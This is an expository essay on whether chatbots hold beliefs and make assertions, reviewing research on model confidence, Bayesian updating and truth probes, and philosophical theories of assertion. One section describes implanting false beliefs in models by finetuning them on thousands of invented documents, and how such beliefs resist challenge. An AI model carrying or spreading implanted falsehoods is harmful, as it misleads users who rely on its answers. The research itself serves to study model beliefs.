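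The researchers tested how far a belief depends on what the model has already written. For 30 cases in each domain, they had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, then drew five probabilities after each piece. About half the variation in the probabilities for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. A model may therefore settle on a higher probability in one conversation than in another because its reasoning went differently. For example, a chatbot that has begun its reply by describing the research on learning styles may be more doubtful about them for the rest of that conversation than one that has begun by listing posters. Still, answers given after one piece of reasoning helped to predict those given after another, so some of the belief seems to come from the model's weights. This suggests that the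 belief belongs neither wholly to the model nor wholly to the instance.

### Stated probabilities that do not match choices

Earlier work had found much less agreement between models' answers and their choices. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models how likely the events in 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus were. In a separate exchange, they showed each model a market's probability for the event and asked it to bet. Someone who thinks an event has a 50% chance should bet on it if the market's probability is 45% and against it if the market's probability is 55%.

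All the models except Gemma 2 9B picked the right side in a practice round with a fair coin. On the real questions, no model bet on the side favoured by its stated confidence more than 79% of the time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini often placed most of their bets on the wrong side. Across the study's experiments, models that did better at a task tended to be somewhat more consistent, but calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, had little relation to consistency. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model with well-calibrated confidence, was sometimes less consistent than small open models.

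In another test, Pal and colleagues gave the models trivia questions and a search tool that would return the correct answer, and told them to use it only if unsure. Most models searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low. For Mistral Small and Llama 3.1 8B, one measure of confidence was almost unrelated to whether the model searched.

When Pal and colleagues changed how much weight the model should give to large losses, it nearly always still bet on the same side, so something steady was guiding its bets, even if that was not the probability it stated. Pal and colleagues think their measures of confidence may have missed whatever the models relied on, but also that a model may have no fixed confidence to measure. The betting prompt may also have affected the bets, since it included the market's price and a worked example of how much to bet on "Yes". A model that gave the market's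 price a little weight would have had reason to bet less, but not to change sides.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang, Wilder and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four medical tasks involving heart disease, diabetes, feverish children and crying children. For each patient, the model stated the probability of a diagnosis in one conversation. In another, it made the diagnosis, ruled it out or declined to decide.

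Yamin and colleagues' main test checks whether a model acts on information that it leaves out of its stated probability. Suppose a model gives two patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only one of them. If the 30% reflects all the information the model has, the diagnosed patient should be no more likely to be ill than the other. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions did carry extra information about who was ill, though in most the amount was small. Taking the decision into account reduced the error in predicting illness by 15% on average for Llama-4 Scout and by 5% or 6% for the other models.

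They also checked whether the models' choices moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. The choices clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. In six others, the results were compatible with a weaker version of the pattern, and only Llama-4 Scout's choices about feverish children clearly broke it. A model that passes both tests behaves exactly as some roughly rational agent with that belief would. It might still be misreporting what it believes, since a clever enough deceiver could also pass.

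The models did worse when Yamin and colleagues tested whether their stated probabilities were consistent with one another. If 30% of patients have a certain symptom, and the disease affects half of those who have it and a tenth of those who don't, then 22% of all patients should have the disease. The models often broke this averaging rule, and the models whose choices best fitted their probabilities were not always the ones that followed it. People break such rules too, so it would be too strict to deny that a model believes anything because its probabilities are inconsistent.

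These studies conflict less than they seem to. No model appears in more than one of them, and Pal and colleagues tested none as recent as GPT-5 or GPT-5.6 Terra. The studies also measure different things. Smolin and Wilder learn from the data how a model turns its belief into a choice, so a model that bets only when the odds are better than it needs can still score well. Pal and colleagues compare each bet with the one that the stated probability would justify, so they count the same habit as a mistake. Yamin and colleagues test whether the stated probability leaves anything out. Even if a strong model's stated probability does, it can still capture most of what matters. Their finding that the gap is small for strong models fits Smolin and Wilder's result of over 90%.

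These differences don't explain why GPT-4o often bet against its own estimate, since a cautious bettor would bet less or not at all. Nobody has repeated that experiment on the models that Smolin and Wilder found most coherent, so we can't yet say whether newer models no longer make this mistake or whether the kidney and Werewolf cases are too easy to reveal it.

Studies of when models decline to answer also give mixed results. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was informative about their accuracy, yet they mostly kept answering even when a wrong answer carried a heavy penalty. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question, report their confidence and then decide whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Their confidence tracked whether they stood by the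 answer more closely than whether it was right. Reported confidence could therefore guide a model's behaviour, as a belief should, even if users can't rely on it to judge whether an answer is right.

### Changing a belief when evidence arrives

Helton's argument requires a believer to be able to revise its beliefs in response to evidence. Bayes' theorem gives an exact standard for revision. The new odds of a claim should equal the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the chatbot gives a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, to the claim that matching helps pupils. The parent then shows it a good experiment whose result is three times more likely if matching helps than if it doesn't. The odds should rise to 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%.

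*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* measured how closely models from five families followed Bayes' theorem before any post-training. Larger and more capable models followed it more closely, though this doesn't show that they followed it well. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models which answered without reasoning first did not update accurately, even in a simple case where a formula gives the exact answer. Probabilities from separate conversations often broke basic rules, for instance by failing to add up to 1. Within a single conversation, the stronger models' probabilities were mostly coherent. We would expect this pattern if the instance of the model in each conversation had its own beliefs.

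Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for a model to take evidence into account. Some gave nearly Bayesian results, and others seemed to follow a rule of thumb that the model had learned. The rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' assumptions about the world are partly wrong, because a correct calculation from bad assumptions can be less accurate than a rule of thumb. Their result concerns how beliefs change, so it is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's finding that a belief and a choice fit together at a given moment. It also shows why we shouldn't make Bayes' theorem a condition of having beliefs, since a doctor whose hunches are more accurate than her calculations can still believe that a patient is ill.

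Inconsistency over a long exchange may be a more serious problem. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* had models play a version of twenty questions, in which the model secretly picks something and answers "yes" or "no" to the user's guesses. The models struggled to stick to one target as the game went on. A person would remember their pick, but a model that never writes its choice down may not have made one. This is weak evidence about ordinary beliefs, because the model couldn't have learned its secret choice in training. But it does mean we can't assume a chatbot has something in mind just because it talks as though it does.

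### Looking for truth inside the network

Behaviour alone will not satisfy a representationalist. When a model reads a sentence, each layer of the network produces activity that researchers can record as a long list of numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read some feature of the sentence from those numbers. Building one that looks for truth takes four steps:

1. Collect sentences that are known to be true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan".
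2. Run each sentence through the model and record the activity in one layer, often at the last token.
3. Choose a weight for each number in the list, so that the weighted total tends to be high for true sentences and low for false ones.
4. Test these weights on new sentences, preferably about other subjects.

The model does not change. If the probe does well in the last step, the model's activity contains information that separates those true sentences from those false ones. But that information might concern something other than truth, such as how often people say a thing, and the model might not use it.

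In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards for deciding whether an inner state of this kind is like a belief. The state should be accurate on matters where we expect the model to be right. It should be coherent, so that it does not mark both a sentence and its negation as true. It should be uniform, with the same feature marking truth in geography, medicine and every other subject. Finally, the model should use the state to produce its answers and choices. Yamin and colleagues see their tests as a way to check this last standard without looking inside the model.

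Early truth probes failed on coherence. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes that did well on plain statements often did little better than guessing on the same statements with "not" added. A sentence and its negation share nearly all their words, so a probe that had only learned to detect familiar combinations, such as "Paris" with "France", would tend to classify both sentences the same way.

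In 2024, Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler gave a more exact explanation of why a probe can fail on negated sentences. They found two features in the activity of several models. One is positive for true sentences and negative for false ones. The other follows the truth of the sentence with any "not" removed. The two features always match in sentences without negations, so a probe trained only on those may learn to add them together. In a simplified version, a true plain sentence scores 1 + 1 = 2 and a false one scores −2, so the probe can easily separate them. But "Paris is not in Japan" scores 1 − 1 = 0, because the sentence is true and "Paris is in Japan" is false. "Paris is not in France" also scores 0, from −1 + 1, so the probe can't tell the two sentences apart.

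The learning-styles claim is a negated sentence, since it says that matching does not improve results. A probe that mostly tracked whether the sentence would be true without its "not" could wrongly indicate that the chatbot disbelieved its own correction. Researchers can avoid this mistake by training the probe on both affirmative and negated sentences, so that it doesn't rely on the feature that "not" reverses.

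In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark altered a model's activity along the direction that separated true statements from false ones, and the model then treated some false statements as true and some true ones as false. This is some evidence that the model uses that direction, because the result is hard to explain otherwise. But most work of this kind has used short, uncontroversial sentences about topics such as cities, so it is weaker evidence about how models handle claims that many people get wrong.

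This kind of probe is also limited as evidence of the model's own view. Yamin and colleagues note that researchers train it with labels they supply themselves, so some of what it finds may come from the labels. If the model and the researchers agree about every training sentence, the probe can't easily separate what the model takes to be true from what is true.

A model's inner activity can also differ from its stated answer. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared models' internal beliefs with the ones they stated during games with hidden information. In the early rounds, changes in the internal beliefs followed Bayes' theorem much more closely than changes in the stated ones, but both drifted away from it as the game continued. If this holds more widely, a chatbot may follow the evidence better than its words suggest, at least near the start of a conversation.

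### Implanting a false belief

Researchers can also study what a belief is like inside a model by creating one. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make models believe 24 false or doubtful claims, then tested how deep each belief went. One was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is about 350°F). Others ranged from plausible recent news to the obvious falsehood that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

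Slocum and colleagues compared three methods. The simplest was to put a persuasive passage in the model's instructions. The second edited the parts of the network that seemed to store the relevant fact. In the third, synthetic document finetuning, another language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, set in a world where the claim was true. The researchers then trained the model on these documents and the same number of ordinary web pages. Most of the tests used Llama 3.3 70B.

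To see how widely a belief spread, they gave the model tasks where the claim mattered but wasn't mentioned. For the cake claim, they asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens would wear out sooner. The edited models mostly didn't use the false claim in these tasks. The instructed models and those trained on documents generally did, though less reliably when the claim was egregious.

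To test the models under pressure, Slocum and colleagues told them that they might have learned something false and should answer from first principles, asked them to find the errors in a text that supported the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. The instructed models often gave the claim up, while those trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes argued back with details from the invented documents. Longer reasoning made little difference. In one answer, a second model that had learned the cake claim, Qwen3 32B, mentioned that 350°F was the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

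Suppose a company sells learning-styles quizzes and instructs its chatbot to recommend matching. On these results, the chatbot would probably plan the daughter's revision around pictures, but it might drop the idea as soon as the parent asked whether the evidence was good. A chatbot trained on thousands of invented studies in favour of matching would be more likely to defend it. There would be more reason to say that the second chatbot believed its advice, even though it would be a worse adviser.

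Even document training did not always produce a steady belief. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text. The model lacked the consistency across situations that most theories of belief require, whether we say that it half believed the law or only acted as if it did.

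Slocum and colleagues also looked inside the models by training a truth probe on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, then applying it to the implanted claims. Except for the most egregious claims, the probe mostly classed the implanted version as true and the correct version as false. It did the same for the instructed models, even though their belief often collapsed under questioning. The probe seems to have detected what the model was treating as true in that conversation, which the model may not maintain when challenged.

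Slocum and colleagues used a stricter probe to look for any single feature that could separate implanted falsehoods from genuine facts. They taught a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, 20 false claims and 20 true ones in the same way, so that the probe could not succeed merely by detecting which claims came from invented documents. The probe identified most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones that the model had learned from documents, including all those about events after its original training ended and three of the five about earlier events.

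The fact that a probe can distinguish implanted claims from others doesn't show that the model disbelieves them. When Slocum and colleagues examined what the probe was responding to, they found features connected with truth, but also with hypothetical situations and with how normal a text seemed. The model may store some implanted claims much as a person remembers the plot of a novel. Or the probe may have been responding to words of surprise, which the invented documents used more than ordinary web pages do.

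The plausible claims come fairly close to being beliefs by Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. The model uses them in its work, and the stricter probe groups them with facts from many other subjects. They fail on accuracy only because Slocum and colleagues deliberately chose false claims. People can also believe falsehoods they read in a deceptive textbook, so this failure is stronger evidence that the model is unreliable than that it lacks the belief.

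*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to give a model beliefs as deep as those produced by training, but as easily as writing an instruction. It fine-tuned a model once on documents about many false facts, each with the fact stated at the top, to try to teach it to treat any new fact in its prompt as something it already knew. This worked nearly as well as training on each fact separately on some tests but less well on others, and belief became more common as the number of training facts grew. If the method improves, a company could give its chatbot a lasting belief in learning styles by adding a sentence to its hidden instructions.

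## Can a system assert something it does not believe?

People often assert things they don't believe. A press officer may announce that the minister has full confidence in a colleague without believing it. A car dealer who knows the brakes are failing tells a buyer they are fine, and this counts as a lie only because the dealer asserted it. So even if the chatbot believes nothing about learning styles, it might have asserted that matching does not improve results. Whether it did depends on what makes an utterance an assertion.

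### How people assert things

An old account, going back at least to Kant, is that an assertion expresses the speaker's belief. Liars don't believe what they assert, so the account needs some adjustment. Bernard Williams held that an insincere speaker intends the hearer to think that the speaker believes what they say. Many liars do intend this, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Assertion* notes that a stonewalling speaker may repeat a claim without any hope of convincing anyone. Max Black and Donald Davidson suggested, more loosely, that speakers represent themselves as believing what they assert.

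This would explain why it is odd to say "It is raining but I don't believe that it is raining", even though the sentence could be true. The puzzle is known as Moore's paradox, after the philosopher G. E. Moore, and the chatbot's reply may be an example of it. If "I have no opinions" means that the chatbot believes nothing, then it tells the parent that matching does not improve results while denying that it believes this. A person who did the same would seem to make the claim and take it back at once.

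Timothy Williamson instead started from the rule that one must assert something only if one knows it. An utterance is an assertion because this rule applies to it, and a speaker who breaks the rule has still made an assertion, though a bad one. The rule would explain why "How do you know that?" is a fair response to most assertions, and why it seems wrong to tell someone flatly that their lottery ticket has lost merely because the odds were against it. But "Are you sure?" is also a fair response, even though few people think we may assert only what we are certain of. The rule also seems too harsh on someone who says they have a cat at home, unaware that someone has just stolen it.

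Jennifer Lackey argues against the knowledge rule with the example of a teacher called Stella. Stella is a firm creationist, but she recognises that the scientific evidence favours evolution, and she tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She does not believe this, so she does not know it, yet she seems to be doing what a teacher should. Lackey concludes that to assert a claim properly, a speaker needs only grounds that would make it reasonable to believe. The pupils also seem to gain knowledge that Stella herself lacks, since what she tells them is true and she says it because the evidence supports it.

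A defender of the knowledge rule might reply that Stella speaks for biologists, as the press officer speaks for the minister, and that the biologists do know. Even then, her pupils learn from words she disbelieves. The parent could learn in the same way from a chatbot that passes on what researchers found.

The cases of Stella and the dealer show that a speaker can assert something without believing it, but they don't show that a thing with no beliefs at all can assert anything. Stella believes other things, including that the evidence favours evolution, and she decides to set her own view aside. The dealer has to have a view about the brakes in order to hide it. Williams thought that a thing without beliefs couldn't assert anything, because he understood assertion as deciding to say something that may or may not match what one believes.

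The account of assertion that demands least of the speaker's mind says that to assert something is to commit yourself to its truth. Marsili describes this view as influential in *The definition of assertion*. Michael Rescorla's version doesn't restrict what people may assert, but it requires them to defend or withdraw a claim when challenged. The dealer and Stella both take on this commitment. If a pupil asked Stella about the fossils, "I never said I believed it" would not be an adequate answer. A chatbot can produce a defence or a retraction, but it is less clear whether that behaviour is enough for commitment, or whether somebody must also be able to hold the speaker to it.

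### Whether a chatbot has anything to lose

In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) think there is a serious case that chatbots make assertions. Chatbots defend and explain what they say, mostly avoid blatant contradiction, and often withdraw claims that turn out to have no support. They also seem to use words for different purposes at different times. We would worry about a false statement on learning styles in advice to a parent, but not in a short story the parent had asked for, which suggests that we already distinguish what a chatbot presents as fact from what it doesn't. People also keep using chatbots partly because the replies are informative often enough.

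In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for a system to make assertions. The first is that its outputs have a descriptive function, roughly the function of being true or informative. A base model fails this requirement because its outputs need only be likely continuations of the text, but a model trained further for correctness may meet it. The second is that those who deal with the system can sanction it. As Williams and Bayne explain it, this requires that people track the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

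The parent can keep track of how often the chatbot is right. Some chatbots may be sensitive to such judgements, since human feedback shapes their answers in post-training. But Butlin and Viebahn argue that losing credibility is not bad for a chatbot, because it has no interests. It would probably need to be conscious or care about something to have any.

They support this with an imaginary thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its credibility and it responds, but nobody would say that it makes assertions or that the button punishes it. Williams and Bayne agree about the thermometer but doubt that interests are all it lacks. The thermometer also cannot explain a reading, defend it or tell a story instead. If engineers added these abilities, we would be less sure that it made no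 assertions.

Williams and Bayne propose a middle position, that chatbots make "proto-assertions", which fall short of full assertion. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks about her day makes a proto-assertion that she went to the zoo. She only partly understands the words, has a limited grasp of what other people know and doesn't worry about her reputation for accuracy. Williams and Bayne think chatbots proto-assert too, because chatbots partly understand many concepts, have inner states somewhat like beliefs, and respond to correction to some extent. Chatbots needn't resemble toddlers in every detail, and they probably follow the rules of assertion more closely, though Williams and Bayne find it plausible that toddlers are nearer to full assertion overall.

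Mitchell Green and Jan Michel object that asserting, promising and betting don't come in degrees. This is convincing about bets, since a person has either placed one or not. It is less convincing about the toddler, because it would be strange if she began to assert things at one particular moment. Still, adults take responsibility for a toddler's mistakes, and she will eventually take it on herself. Calling the chatbot a proto-asserter doesn't establish who is responsible for the advice it gives the parent.

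### Who answers for the chatbot's claim?

A person or company may be asserting things through the chatbot. The philosopher Philip Nickel compares machine speech to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but the request is her father's. Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can use AI systems to make such proxy assertions, but they distinguish two kinds of spokesperson. Someone who reads out a script only passes on another person's assertion. A spokesperson with more freedom makes their own assertions about what the other person thinks, and so needs all the abilities that assertion normally requires.

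If an education charity wrote a paragraph about learning styles and programmed a chatbot to display it, the charity would be correcting the parent. A general-purpose chatbot composes its own paragraph, which nobody at the company has read. An organisation can still endorse such replies in advance, as in Green and Michel's example of a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. A school could likewise commit to standing behind what its chatbot told parents. But Williams and Bayne point out that most people's conversations with chatbots involve no such commitment.

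Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that often nobody is responsible for a chatbot's claims. Speakers usually owe this responsibility to a particular person. Someone who tells a friend that the bank opens on Sundays owes that friend, but not the rest of the town, an apology or an excuse if it is shut. Löhr imagines a future household assistant that runs its owner's devices and keeps learning from the owner. The owner tells it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. The manufacturer can reply that the assistant isn't defective and is still learning, and that no engineer could have predicted the mistake. The owner can't hold the manufacturer to the assistant's word, and the assistant doesn't seem to be the kind of thing that anyone can hold responsible.

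Löhr thinks we must either deny that chatbots speak at all, which would leave us with no words for what they do, or widen our idea of responsibility to include them. He prefers the second option. But a manufacturer that sells an unpredictable product could accept responsibility for the product's mistakes as a condition of selling it, much as an insurer agrees to pay for accidents it can't foresee. Companies that didn't do this would be choosing to leave the gap in responsibility open. It is also unclear what a chatbot would have to do to bear responsibility, beyond apologising and correcting itself, which it can already do.

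In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and colleagues (2025) argue that only a moral agent can give reasons in a discussion, and that a machine's output can justify a belief only where people accept responsibility for it. This seems too strong. A reliable fuel gauge gives a driver good reason to believe that the tank is nearly empty, even if its maker went out of business years ago. But the parent is in a weaker position than the driver because they can't easily find out how reliable the chatbot is about education research. Knowing that someone competent had taken responsibility for the answer would help.

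### Cooperation, meaning and make-believe

Almotahari (2025) argues in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* that language models can't assert because they are not cooperative speakers. His idea of cooperation comes from Paul Grice, who treated conversation as a joint activity in which each speaker contributes what the exchange requires. On Almotahari's view, a cooperative speaker must have discursive respect, a disposition to take proper account of the hearer's goal in the conversation and act accordingly. A teacher with discursive respect who knew the research would mention the problem with learning styles instead of just handing over a timetable. Almotahari holds that asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge through this kind of cooperation. The lying dealer has this ability without using it, but a language model lacks it.

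Almotahari denies that a good chatbot has this disposition, though it may appear to. He argues that when two parties share a task and one respects the other's goals, the other ought to return that respect, since otherwise they are free-riding. But he maintains that we don't owe language models any such respect, and he infers that they have none for us.

This inference is doubtful. If the parent lies to the chatbot about the daughter's marks, perhaps they do it no wrong simply because the chatbot has no interests, even though it takes the parent's goals into account. Almotahari says that free-riding can be unfair without interfering with anyone's goals, but it is hard to see how free-riding could be unfair to something that can't be harmed or benefited. He also uses "assertion" for one particular way of passing on knowledge and allows that others might use the word more broadly.

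Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue more radically, in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, that language models' sentences have no meaning because the models lack the necessary intentions. A speaker's intentions settle whether "A bat is stuck in the window" is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, because any string of sounds could have had a different meaning, and a speaker's intentions help to determine which conventions apply. For example, "There is something in the boot" means one thing in Canadian English and may mean another in British English. When a teacher says that matching does not improve results, there is a fact about whether "results" means exam marks or understanding, but on their view there is no such fact when the chatbot produces the same words.

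Lederman and Mahowald start from a similar principle but reason in the opposite direction, from the apparent meaning of new names to the model's intentions. We can't tell from the principle alone which side is right. If the parent asked what "results" meant and the chatbot consistently answered "exam marks", an interpretivist would see this as some evidence of an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from a model's outputs, so the parent could learn about the research either way.

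Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, tries to explain how people learn from words that are literally meaningless. He thinks users take part in a kind of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who speaks. If an actor playing Brutus stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience will imagine a dagger, regardless of what the farmer who grew the banana intended. Mallory thinks a chatbot's text can be a prop in the same way. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him write the chatbot ELIZA, but soon after she started using it, she asked him to leave the room. He worried that the program encouraged delusional thinking in normal people. On Mallory's interpretation, she could have known it was a program while imagining it was a therapist.

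People can also learn about the real world through make-believe. Someone who hears that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot has to imagine Italy as a boot, and then knows roughly where to find the town. Similarly, the parent could play along with an imaginary adviser and learn about real studies. Williams and Bayne object that, on this view, a chatbot differs from a calculator only in being a better prop for a conversation. Another difficulty is that many users don't seem to be imagining anything. The parent, for example, wants a revision plan and may start using it on Monday.

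### Frankish's chat game

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, grants chatbots many beliefs but denies that they assert anything. He deliberately adopts a theory generous to them, Dennett's intentional stance, and tests it by asking ChatGPT 3.5 a series of questions about where the novelist Balzac married. It answered that the wedding was in Berdychiv, Ukraine, that Balzac was not in Rome that day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a fan who wanted to see where he married should go there. Frankish argues that we could have predicted these answers only by supposing that the model believed Balzac married in Berdychiv. In another trial it said Paris, but he still thinks we could usefully ascribe millions of beliefs to it.

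Beliefs alone don't explain an action. Someone who believes a building is on fire will run out only if they also want to live. When we take the intentional stance, we ascribe to a system the desires it ought to have given its needs. Frankish can't see what need a chatbot would meet by informing or warning anyone. People depend on one another to survive, while a chatbot doesn't have to keep itself alive or reproduce.

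Frankish compares the chatbot to a chess computer. We can predict the computer's moves by supposing that it wants to play chess, without adding that it enjoys the game or hopes to impress its opponent. Similarly, he thinks a chatbot wants only to play what he calls the chat game. The game has one player, who receives text from an unknown source and must reply as a cooperative speaker would, with text that is informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Instructions to write fiction or verse, for example, can temporarily change the rules.

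On this account, the chatbot believes that matching does not improve results. It also believes that saying so is a good move at this point in the game, and it makes the move because it wants to play. It is not correcting or advising the parent. If the parent abandons the plan for visual revision, the chatbot's words caused the change, but the chatbot did not persuade anyone. Frankish concedes that we might be able to interpret people the same way if they did nothing but talk. We ascribe more desires to people because what they say fits with the many other things they do.

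Frankish compares a chatbot's beliefs to what Dennett called opinions, which are commitments to the truth of particular sentences. Once people have language, they encounter sentences and have to sort them into true and false. Dennett's example comes from Chekhov's *Three Sisters*, in which a character reads in a newspaper that Balzac was married in Berdichev. Dennett never forgot the sentence and would have bet on it in a quiz show. He contrasted this opinion with his perceptual beliefs of the moment, which he had not put into words.

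People can have opinions in Dennett's sense about things they barely understand. Many of us would agree that quarks have half-integer spin without being able to explain what this means. So a chatbot that says it has no opinions may have many things close to opinions in this sense, including one about the sentence "Matching does not improve results". This would not give it opinions in the ordinary sense, such as a view on whether schools should abolish homework.

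People also use sentences to decide what to do. Someone who accepts that they should avoid monosodium glutamate and that a brand of crackers contains it may conclude that they should not eat the crackers, and leave them on the shelf. Frankish uses the term "superbelief" for a commitment to using a claim as a premise in this way. If the parent accepts what the chatbot says about matching, they can use it to work out a different revision plan and then follow that plan. Frankish thinks that a chatbot is able to reason this way but can't use its conclusions for anything.

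### Agents that act on what they say

Frankish was writing about systems that only produce text, and his argument depends heavily on this. Many agents now also act through other software. Suppose the parent asks one to organise the daughter's revision. It writes in its notes that matching does not improve results, cancels an order for colour-coded posters and books practice tests instead. The agent has used that sentence as a premise and acted on the conclusion, which is close to having a superbelief.

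Frankish could reply that an agent's instructions to other software are also text, so they are just new moves in the chat game. Any other goals the agent had would be means to playing the game well, and he already allows for such desires. But this reply becomes less plausible as the agent does more. Suppose it emails the daughter's tutor to say that a test has moved to Thursday, the email bounces, and the agent finds another address and tries again. A player who wanted only to produce a suitable message would have finished after the first email. We can predict the second email by supposing that the agent wants the tutor to know about the test. By Frankish's own standard, this is a reason to ascribe to the agent a desire to inform someone.

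Frankish ascribes to a chess computer a desire to play chess, though it has no need to play. He could still deny that an agent wants to tell anyone anything, because it has no biological needs. But if training can give a system a desire to chat without any underlying need, it might also give a system a desire to inform. The parent's chatbot is a harder case than the agent because it writes a reply and stops, so treating it as playing the chat game may predict its behaviour as well as any richer account would.

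### Whether the chatbot disputes the parent's claim

The chatbot disputes the parent's assumption in the full sense only if it asserts something that conflicts with that assumption. The table shows what each view implies about the chatbot's statement that matching does not improve results.

| View | Does the chatbot assert this? |
|---|---|
| Assertion expresses belief | Only if it can represent itself as believing the claim, and its disclaimer doesn't cancel this |
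| Assertion is subject to a norm | Yes, if the norm applies to its replies |
| Assertion is a commitment | Yes, if defending and retracting claims is enough |
| Butlin and Viebahn | No, though a person or organisation might assert it through the chatbot |
| Williams and Bayne | To some degree |
| Almotahari | No, because it is not a cooperative speaker |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | No, because its words have no meaning |
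| Mallory | Only in make-believe |
| Frankish | No, it makes a move in the chat game |
| Löhr | Yes, if we extend responsibility to it |

Belief matters less to these verdicts than the sincerity premise suggests. Frankish allows that the chatbot believes its claim but denies that it asserts anything. On a commitment account, the chatbot could assert the claim without believing it. The commitment account seems the most useful for the parent, because they can test part of it in the conversation. If they ask why matching doesn't work, the chatbot should be able to describe a fair experiment and say that good ones have not found a benefit. If it withdraws the claim only because the parent insists that their daughter is different, it was not standing by the claim even in this limited sense.

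A good defence of the advice does not settle who is responsible if the advice is wrong. If a teacher's advice turned out badly, the parent could ask the teacher to explain it months later, and the teacher would have some reason to care. A chatbot might apologise in a new conversation, but that instance may have no record of giving the advice. Unless the company or a school has agreed to take responsibility for what the chatbot says, the parent may have nobody else to ask.

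## Why do chatbots deny having opinions and then give them?

Moore's paradox is that it is odd to assert "It is raining, but I don't believe it", apparently because the first half implies a belief that the second half denies. The oddity arises only when people talk about their own current beliefs. "It is raining, but she doesn't believe it" is ordinary, and so is "It was raining, but I didn't believe it".

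Moore's sentence causes trouble in thought as well as in speech. Let p be "it is raining" and let B mean "I believe that". Someone who believed Moore's sentence would be in this state:

B(p and not-Bp)

Someone who believes "p, and I don't believe p" normally believes both halves, so they believe p. Believing p makes the second half false, which makes the whole sentence false.

If learning styles don't work and a chatbot has no beliefs, then it speaks truly when it says "Learning styles do not work, but I don't believe that." Any remaining oddity must come from the act of asserting, so it depends on whether the chatbot asserts anything. A notice at a swimming pool could read "The pool closes at six. This notice has no beliefs." Swimmers would find the second sentence strange, but they would still leave by six, because the council is using the notice to tell them when the pool closes.

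The chatbot in the parent's conversation also denied having opinions, which is not quite the same as denying that it has beliefs. "I have no opinions, but water boils at a lower temperature up a mountain" sounds a little pompous but makes sense, whereas "I have no opinions, but the government should resign" is absurd because the second half is an opinion. The chatbot's sentence about learning styles is closer to the one about water because it reports experimental findings, though many teachers would dispute it. How odd it sounds depends on what the chatbot means by saying it has no opinions.

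### What the denial could mean

The denial might mean that the chatbot has no mental states at all. In that case, the reply is like Moore's sentence if the chatbot itself asserts the claim about learning styles, and like the pool notice if it only passes on what researchers have asserted. Either way, the two halves of the reply don't contradict each other. But the denial is a bold claim about an unsettled question, since on several theories of belief a consistent chatbot does believe things.

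A more modest reading is that the chatbot has no personal stake in the matter, such as a child at the school or revision guides to sell. It could then give any view without contradicting itself, including that primary schools should keep homework, because people can form opinions about things they have no stake in, as judges are paid to do. This reading may be too generous to chatbots, though, since the companies that make them have commercial reasons to want users to like the answers.

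Or the chatbot might mean that it takes no side on questions of value that reasonable people dispute. If so, it can correct the parent about learning styles but can't recommend keeping homework. This is probably the most charitable reading of its reply.

Finally, the chatbot might have views and choose not to share them, as a civil servant does when a member of the public asks how she votes. This too is compatible with the correction about learning styles, but the chatbot would be going back on its decision if it then said that schools should keep homework. To decline honestly, it would have to say something like "I'd rather not give my opinion", because "I have no opinions" would be false.

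A parent who hears only "I have no opinions" can't tell whether the chatbot is saying it has no mind at all or is being discreet. They may wonder why they should listen to something with no mind, or try to coax out an opinion they think it is withholding.

### Where the disclaimers come from

A base model has no special tendency to deny having opinions, but in 2023 post-training usually taught the assistant to give a stock disclaimer. In International Policy Digest's *The Volatile Opinions of ChatGPT and Bard*, ChatGPT 3.5 answered a question about its views on politics and religion with "No, I don't have personal opinions or beliefs". Google's chatbot Bard gave much the same answer. But Bard said it liked apple pie when asked, and called the combination of apples, crust and cinnamon "simply irresistible".

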